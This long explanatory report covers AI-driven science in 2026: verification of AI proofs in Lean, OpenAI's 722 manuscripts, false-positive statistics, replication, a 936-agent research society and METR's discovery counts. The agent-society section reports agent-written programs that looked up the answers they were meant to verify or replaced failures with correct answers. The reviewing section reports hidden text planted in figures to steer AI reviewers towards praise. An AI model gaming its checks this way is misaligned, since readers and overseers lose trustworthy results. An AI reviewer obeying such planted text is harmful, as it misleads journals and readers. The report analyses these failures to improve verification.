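Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. The statement caused no trouble because experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main library. In a separate check, reported in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a second kernel accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million declarations that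 the theorems depend on.

Ordinary proofs take much longer to check. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A specialist had been reading the draft for months before it went online, on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Readers using AI models then reported problems within about eight hours. Models can therefore help check ordinary proofs too, although people still have to confirm the problems they report.

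Understanding Alpöge's proof will take far longer than checking it. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long when written out, and would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Within two days Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide, but the guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that other mathematicians have proposed a joint project to extract a proof that people can read.

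Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". He believes such theorems, but doesn't think he knows they are true until he has studied the proofs. That's a fair description, although anyone with a big enough computer can rerun Lean's check. Mathematicians used to treat a new proof as a sign that its author understood something. Because AI has made that sign unreliable, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to give good explanations the kind of credit they have given to proofs.

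### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof got so much attention because it was a single, famous result. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was a harder test of checking. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and it published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of those problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 more within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

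About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. Roughly 400 had none, so OpenAI withdrew less than 1% of the unchecked papers. This rate is low, but it only counts errors that somebody found within a day.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't verify its main result. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with code, but in about 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining checks would fail, but by mid-November nobody had done them systematically.

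The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can then be true even if the written argument is wrong. A manuscript that OpenAI added in November, on the fastest way to multiply matrices, has a different gap. According to Torres, the written theorem covers methods that use division, while the Lean version covers only methods without it. A classical result by Volker Strassen probably closes this gap, but readers need to know the result to see that.

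Mathematicians have started to organise these checks. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a registry for Lean proofs, intended to make it clearer whether a proof contains cheats such as extra axioms and whether its statement matches the claim. Even with a registry, experts can vet definitions only so fast. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage. For example, a subtly wrong definition could affect everything that people later build on it.

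### Why most positive results can be wrong

Most scientific claims have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. Their evidence comes from tests that sometimes give wrong results, and these errors matter more when few of the ideas being tested are true.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses, 1% of them true, and a laboratory tests them all. The tests detect a true effect 80% of the time (their "power") and give a false positive for 5% of the false hypotheses. The laboratory finds 8 of the 10 true hypotheses but also gets about 50 false positives from the other 990, so only about 14% of its positive results are true.

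In general, if *q* is the share of hypotheses that are true and *α* is the false-positive rate,

share of positives that are true = (power × *q*) / (power × *q* + *α* × (1 − *q*)).

The laboratory can improve this share in several ways:

| For 1,000 hypotheses | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Better selection, so 10% are true | 80 | 45 | 64% |
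| Stricter tests, with a 0.5% false-positive rate | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Repeating every positive test with new data | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Better selection and repeated tests | 64 | 2.3 | 97% |

Better selection increases the number of discoveries the most. A tenfold improvement is ambitious but conceivable, since the simulation filter in the earlier materials example raised the share of good candidates from 1% to about 7.5%. Stricter tests need about 70% more data to keep the same power. Repeating the positives takes only 58 extra tests, or 6% more work, but loses one or two true discoveries.

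The formula also shows why mathematics is a special case. If *α* is practically zero, every accepted proof is right even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. A company can therefore give a model 4,000 problems and ignore the failures, but a biologist who did the same with ordinary statistical tests would mostly collect false positives.

Generating hypotheses faster doesn't change the percentage of positive results that are true. If AI produced ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality, the laboratory would have 80 true positives and about 495 false ones, and would need to repeat about 575 tests. The percentage would fall if the extra hypotheses were less likely to be true than the original ones. With one true hypothesis in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the positives would be true.

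The 5% rate is an assumption, and AI can make it wrong. In particle physics, researchers compare their data with simulations of what known physics would produce. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) reports that a full simulation takes 1 to 10 seconds per event and a study may need billions of events. Neural networks can imitate the simulation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast, but slight inaccuracies in the imitation can create false discoveries.

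Suppose known physics produces 10,300 events, but the fast simulation predicts 10,000. Random variation in the count is about 100, so the 3% error looks like an excess of three standard deviations. A test designed to raise a false alarm one time in 40 would raise one about 85% of the time. Collecting more data would make the problem worse, because random variation shrinks relative to the total while the 3% error stays the same.

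Readers also need to know about the laboratory's 942 negative results to judge its 58 positive ones, but AI may make published negative results rarer. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that no model in the study spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which states that an effect doesn't exist. In 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of no effect also became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. The timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible, but if the trend continues, it will be harder to judge how surprising a positive result is.

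### Repeating other people's work

Reproducing a result means getting it again from the same data and code, while replicating it requires new data. In the example, rerunning the analysis would reproduce all 50 false positives because the data would be the same. Testing them on new data would eliminate all but two or three.

Even new data won't expose a false positive if the replication has the same flaw as the original study. If half of the false positives came from, say, a contaminated cell line that the second laboratory also used, about 26 false positives would replicate. Only 20% of the replicated results would be true, instead of 72%.

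People do little replication, and the results have been sobering. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the originals. A later project planned to repeat 193 cancer experiments from 53 papers, but after eight years it had finished only 50 experiments from 23 papers. The team couldn't design a repeat of any of the 193 experiments without asking the original scientists for details missing from the papers. Agents could help to track down missing details and write protocols, but people would still have to do lab work such as growing cells.

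Agents have become good at reproducing published results. In CORE-Bench, a 2024 test from Princeton University, agents receive the code and data from published papers and must reproduce the results. The best agent initially completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95%, after the researchers corrected grading errors. OpenAI's PaperBench is harder because agents must write the code for machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent earned 21% of the marks in April 2025, and today's agents probably do much better.

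In AI research, writing new code and training a new model can be a true replication, so agents may soon be able to repeat a large share of the field's experiments. In biology or psychology, agents can repeat only the analysis.

Agents also have trouble finding existing replications. According to Torres, René Bekkers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested 15 AI search tools on 48 known replications in research on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third, and all 15 together found only half. A system that relied on these tools would often treat a claim as untested when somebody had already repeated the study.

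### A society of 936 AI scientists

Researchers have also tried letting agents check one another. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduced a shared preprint server where groups of agents could build on each other's reports. Later that year, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) described a conference where AI agents were both the main authors and the reviewers.

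A much larger experiment followed in 2026, reported in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors, 19 November). *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most studies involved training or testing small language models, so other agents could check every result by running code.

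The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. When agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Few human research groups could pass such an audit. But the audit only shows that the agents reported their numbers accurately, not that their experiments were well designed.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. The laboratories gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Evans found the opposite trend in human papers, and the contrast suggests that incentives strongly influence whether null results appear.

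#### Reviewing with and without the code

In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal in which agents reviewed the papers. The journal processed 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

Most of the journal's referees read only the text. The journal tested them on flawed and corrected versions of 16 papers. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed versions, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones because the authors had disclosed the limitation. The objections were almost useless for telling the two apart. If half of a journal's papers had the flaw, an objection would raise the chance that a particular paper had it from 50% to 52%.

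Running or reading the code worked much better. When the laboratory ran out of credits and the referees stopped, the agent acting as editor read the code behind three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

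A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. So the text-only reviews contained useful suspicions, but somebody had to run the code to find out which were right.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) measures this in a more controlled way. It plants false claims in AI-written reports and compares how well the same auditor finds them with and without access to the research records. Because the researchers know which claims are false, they don't need another model to judge the auditor.

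The society's agents were weakest at interpretation. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect, which is a mistake because a small study can easily miss a real one. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case they plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement, although every number in such a plot could be correct and traceable in the ledger.

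#### Rigorous, but not very original

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. Both findings need some qualification.

To measure rigour, two Gemini models compared agent studies with 202 matched human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Their overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a strict system for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The Gemini judges read only the text, and in another part of the study all 21 judges of this kind failed a basic test involving scrambled words.

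The shortage of new ideas was clearer in continual learning, which means training models on new material without making them forget the old. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers from leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% for the agents. The comparison favors the human papers, because the conferences had rejected most submissions, while nobody had filtered the agents' studies in the same way. Even so, the gap is probably too wide for selection alone to explain.

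Communication between the agents may have made matters worse. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less.

### Why agreement between models proves little

A journal that finds one AI reviewer unreliable might ask ten. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes.

Suppose each AI reviewer misses 30% of serious flaws. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three will miss only 2.7% of flaws. Now suppose that no reviewer can detect 20% of flaws, and that each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but all three will miss about 20% of flaws, and so would a hundred reviewers.

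As DeBardeleben warned, models with similar training can share blind spots. If a popular textbook contains an error, models from several companies may repeat it because they were trained on the same book, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both models picked at random from three wrong options, they would match about a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

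The 936 agents had the same problem, since many of them ran on the same family of models. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that people can copy agents freely, so a population of agents can repeat the same systematic error many times. Agreement among many agents may therefore be closer to a single opinion than to a consensus. If the reviewers' verdicts served as rewards, their shared errors would also put wrong labels into training.

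Using different model families should help a little, and giving reviewers different evidence should help more. A reviewer that reruns the code can detect a leaked answer even if it was trained on the same data as the author. Lean's checkers also have a precise definition of a valid proof, so when two of them disagree, their developers can work out which one is wrong. There is no such definition of an important finding to settle a disagreement between two models.

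AI reviewers can at least learn to predict how experts rate ideas. Evans reports that 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with these ratings, but a fairly small model trained on them did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. The trained model is useful for sorting a long list of ideas, but the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and the model presumably learned this preference too.

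### The load on human reviewers

Human reviewers were short of time even before AI. By one estimate, they spent more than 100 million hours reviewing in 2020. Their decisions are also inconsistent. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge some of the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study in which researchers graded agents' attempts at the researchers' own unpublished questions, avoided blind peer review because it is "overstretched" and "stochastic".

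The growth in submissions makes this much harder. If every paper submitted to arXiv needed three reviews of five hours each, reviewing the submissions from September 2024 would have taken about 1,900 people working full time for a month, and those from September 2026 would take about 3,800. Many preprints never go to a journal, so the true load is lower, but the number of qualified reviewers hasn't doubled in two years.

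AI reviews are cheap enough to fill the gap several times over, but some authors already exploit them. Torres reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers, telling AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. A human reader wouldn't see the text, but a model might follow it. Simple software can look for hidden text, but authors can also learn what kind of writing a model rates highly and write that way.

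AI would be better used for the checks that people usually skip, such as rerunning the code and comparing each number with the data. Human reviewers could then spend their time judging whether the experiment answers the question. This division suits the strengths of the 936 agents, but it only works if authors share their code and data, which many journals still don't require.

MoltJournal, an experimental server for AI agents, is designed to make the number of reviews grow with the number of papers. An agent must write reviews before it can publish, and where possible the server picks reviewers from different model families. If each paper needs three reviews and its author has to write three, the backlog of unreviewed papers can't keep growing. But a person or another model still has to judge whether each review is good enough to count, and a model may miss the same flaws as the reviewer.

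## Are more discoveries being made?

If AI is speeding up science, confirmed discoveries should be arriving faster, especially in fields where a computer can check them. The number of papers can't show this, so METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used existing lists of unsolved problems, records and software flaws. At that point, only the count of software flaws was rising sharply. AI has since settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so some of METR's conclusions are out of date.

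### METR's counts up to August

METR defines a discovery as any advance in public knowledge, including a faster version of an algorithm. It plotted each series over time and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might start to show. The slope would get steeper whether AI worked alone or helped people work faster, so this method can detect an acceleration but can't measure AI's share of it. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

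The clearest result was for software flaws. The last column assumes that each project kept finding flaws at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Counted up to | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times |
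| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI's role is clearest in the two smaller projects. The records link 15 of cURL's 36 flaws to AI, and AI found at least 18 of OpenSSL's 39. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's entries mention AI, so the records can't show how much of that increase it caused.

The extra flaws may also matter less than the totals suggest. cURL had two flaws rated above "low" severity in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026, but only three of the 14 had a recorded link to AI. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of flaws attackers are known to have used rose 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all flaws. That gap could close, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

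In mathematics, METR found a smaller and less certain acceleration. It checked five lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems by August, counting one that AI only half solved. The best evidence came from a list of 100 problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green. Mathematicians solved 13 of these from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved in the eight months after Green's last revision, two of them by AI. But even at the old rate, there would be about a 13% chance of three or more solutions in eight months. METR called two famous lists, David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize problems, "too sparse" to show any trend.

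AI solutions to a much longer list of problems, posed by Paul Erdős, rose sharply in 2026. However, METR had to use the years of the cited papers to estimate when people solved the older problems, and it couldn't explain an earlier acceleration in 2024.

METR's seven data series on algorithms showed no clear change in the pace of progress. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. The last four yearly releases of Gurobi, which solves scheduling and similar problems, were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster than their predecessors. Progress on MIPLIB, a public collection of such problems, was fastest around 2020. Nobody has beaten the record for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia since October 2023.

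AI contributed to two contests in training small networks quickly. It cut the 2.59-second record for an image-recognition task by about 23%, and made five contributions to nanoGPT, a contest to train a language model. These contributions did not clearly speed up progress in either contest, although unreported AI use may explain some of nanoGPT's steady progress since September 2025. The seventh series, on matrix multiplication, had barely improved since 2010.

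### The problems AI solved in 2026

These are some of the year's most important results. People chose the problems, and in several cases they also guided the search.

| Date | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, is false | OpenAI's model |
| By August | The Jacobian conjecture, about when certain functions can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable |
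| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth force acts on a fluid | OpenAI's agents |
| 6 October | The unique games conjecture, about the difficulty of finding good approximate answers, is true | OpenAI's model |
| 20 November | The Navier–Stokes equations can also break down without an outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI |
| 20 November | The generalised Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge with Claude |
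| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, and later that day OpenAI |
| 23 November | A minimum spanning tree can be found in linear time without using randomness | Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, with main ideas from OpenAI's 6.2 Astra |
| 24 November | The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 | OpenAI |

The Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while a smooth outside force acts on it. The official rules allow such a force, so this settled the problem. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that Alpöge and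 Buckmaster then proved a stronger result, that the speed can become infinite with no outside force. They built an approximate solution numerically and proved that an exact one lies close to it.

VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar-looking quantities. For a grid of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the best known method for the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid takes about 2ⁿ steps. The two companies proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Researchers had seen this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in their field, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

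A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best earlier method that didn't use randomness was already so close to linear time that the new method would save very little time in practice. It matters because it settles a question that had been open for decades.

Few people expected such rapid progress. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

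### Which of METR's conclusions are out of date

Enough of the Millennium Prize Problems have now been solved to show a trend. Mathematicians solved one of the seven in the list's first 26 years, and AI then helped to solve two more in less than eleven weeks. At the old rate, the chance of two solutions coming that close together at any time since 2000 would have been less than 1%.

The Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's list, where the last solution METR could date was from 1998. It and the Navier–Stokes problem are both on Stephen Smale's 1998 list, so their solutions raise the number solved there from five to seven. All three lists therefore show progress, but some of it is the same two proofs counted more than once. The lists also miss a lot, since VP ≠ VNP and the spanning tree algorithm are on none of them.

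METR's "no acceleration" verdict on matrix multiplication is the one that later results have contradicted most. Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids by the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Mathematicians call the lowest possible power ω (omega), and by 2024 they had shown that it was at most 2.371339. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI lowered this upper limit to 2.25 on 6 October, then proved on 24 November that no method can achieve a lower power. The October improvement was about 50 times as large as the previous six put together.

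The new proofs may not make computers multiply matrices faster, because earlier record-breaking methods saved work only on matrices far too large to be useful. The proofs also provide no evidence about the other six algorithm series, which mostly measure how well working programs perform.

### Records for the largest networks

Another series that has risen sharply, but was not included in METR's study, comes from the degree–diameter problem. The problem is to find the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. With three links per point and a maximum of two steps, the largest network has ten points. A point has three neighbours, each of which leads to at most two more points, so there can be no more than 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For most larger cases nobody knows the maximum, so volunteers keep a table of the largest networks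 found so far.

DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in this table from January to 7 October 2026, or nearly five a week. They affected 80 of the table's 126 entries, so the progress was not confined to a few easy cases. A computer can check a record by counting the links and steps in the proposed network.

But the table's history is incomplete. DeBardeleben had to leave out changes without dates and updates that didn't list each record separately, which could make earlier years seem to have fewer new records than they did. He also says the timing alone can't establish that AI caused the increase. The count also gives equal weight to a network that beats the old record by one point and one that doubles it.

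### Why there is no similar count for biology

METR's study has no data series for biology, chemistry or materials science. METR explains that other scientists usually judge work in these fields by its quality, which no single number measures. The study's closest substitute is a set of production costs for 66 technologies, but that data ends in 2013, so it only shows progress before modern AI.

Counts of predicted crystals, such as GNoME's, mostly cover materials that nobody has made. Drug approvals are a better measure of useful results, but trials take so long that if AI doubled the number of good drug candidates in 2026, approvals would hardly rise before the mid-2030s.

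In mid-2026, State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* concluded that no AI system had yet carried out a whole discovery, from choosing the hypothesis to producing a result that independent scientists validated. That fits the small number of laboratory successes so far, but it doesn't show whether these fields as a whole are moving faster.

### Why some fields sped up more than others

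The obvious explanation is that AI helps most where checking is easy, but the public record supports this only in part:

| Field | How people check an answer | Public record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Run the attack and see if it works | Sharp rise |
| Largest networks | Count links and steps by computer | 192 new records by 7 October |
| Mathematics | Use a proof checker or ask experts to read the proof | Some rise by August, then a surge |
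| Algorithm performance | Run the program on a standard test | No clear change by August |
| Biology, chemistry and materials | Do experiments that take days to years | No comparable count in METR's study |

METR suggests four reasons for the uneven pattern: spending, difficulty for models, secrecy and data quality.

Spending matters. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of AI use to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI executives said solving the Navier–Stokes problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems in that effort would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

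But people are more willing to spend money on a field when they can recognise success easily. OpenAI's October release covered about 9% of the problems its model had tried. That rate is good if a computer can help to reject the failures, but poor if each failure takes a month in a laboratory. Spending also doesn't guarantee results. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek, whom METR quotes, said people had used a huge number of tokens on nanoGPT with "not much coming out of it yet".

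How hard the work is for models also depends partly on how easy it is to check, because developers can train models on any task that a program can score. That should favour algorithm performance as much as mathematics, since timing a program is one of the easiest checks. But algorithm performance hasn't accelerated, so easy checking isn't enough. People have been tuning programs like Stockfish for years, so most of the easy gains may be gone. Settling a conjecture also takes only one successful attempt, while a faster trend needs a steady supply of improvements. Still, matrix multiplication showed no acceleration in August either, so a flat trend is a poor guide to what AI will do next.

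Secrecy is a plausible explanation for algorithms used in AI. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it private, and Anthropic has limited how much its Fable 5 model helps outsiders with such work. Anthropic and OpenAI also announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they are withholding their methods. Secrecy doesn't explain Stockfish, whose code anyone can read and improve, and it is unlikely to explain Gurobi, whose makers have good reason to release faster software.

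Data quality makes fields look more different than they are. Every recorded software flaw has a number and a date, while METR often had to guess when somebody solved an Erdős problem. METR thinks poor records tend to hide acceleration. They can also exaggerate it, which may have happened in the degree–diameter table if people recorded earlier progress less carefully.

A deeper problem with this comparison is that it mostly leaves out fields where results are hard to check. METR points out that single-number measures of progress generally exist where checking is easy. These counts therefore can't show how much the difficulty of checking holds the other fields back. The evidence for that comes from how long experiments take.

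### Did mutual training contribute?

Public accounts of the discoveries don't show that any of them came from AI systems training each other. OpenAI attributes the Navier–Stokes result to a new internal model, which it began training on 28 August, and to a very large number of agents. The company doesn't say how it trained the model, so other models may have written some of its practice problems or graded some of its answers.

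The agents helped one another during the search. Those working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI used its Codex system to pass the most useful ideas between groups. This was collaboration rather than training, because the messages didn't change any model's weights. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of training, collaboration and computing power.

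The amount of computing varied widely between results. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, to solve a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity. The Navier–Stokes group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first ones started, so it may have used up to 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI doesn't report whether a smaller group could have done it. Khanna, Putterman and Song got their main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm from a publicly available model, so not every result needed an unreleased one.

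People also contributed to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

In April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel could still say that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single discovery. Since then, according to METR, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning with rewards from outside checks, such as program tests. This change may have mattered more than models teaching each other. Models that train each other can supply problems for this kind of learning, but not the outside checks.

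There is one documented case of mutual training increasing the supply of AI work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that a larger model can produce text faster. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that improvements of this kind raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. With a 15% gain, chips that would have produced 130 billion tokens could produce about 150 billion. This gain is useful but far too small to explain the surge in mathematics.

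To measure the effect directly, a company could train two models with the same amount of computing and the same checks, one on problems written by people and the other on problems written by models. It could then give both models the same open problems and the same number of tokens. OpenAI's collection of 4,000 problems would have been ideal for this, but hundreds of the answers are now public, and future models may learn them during training.
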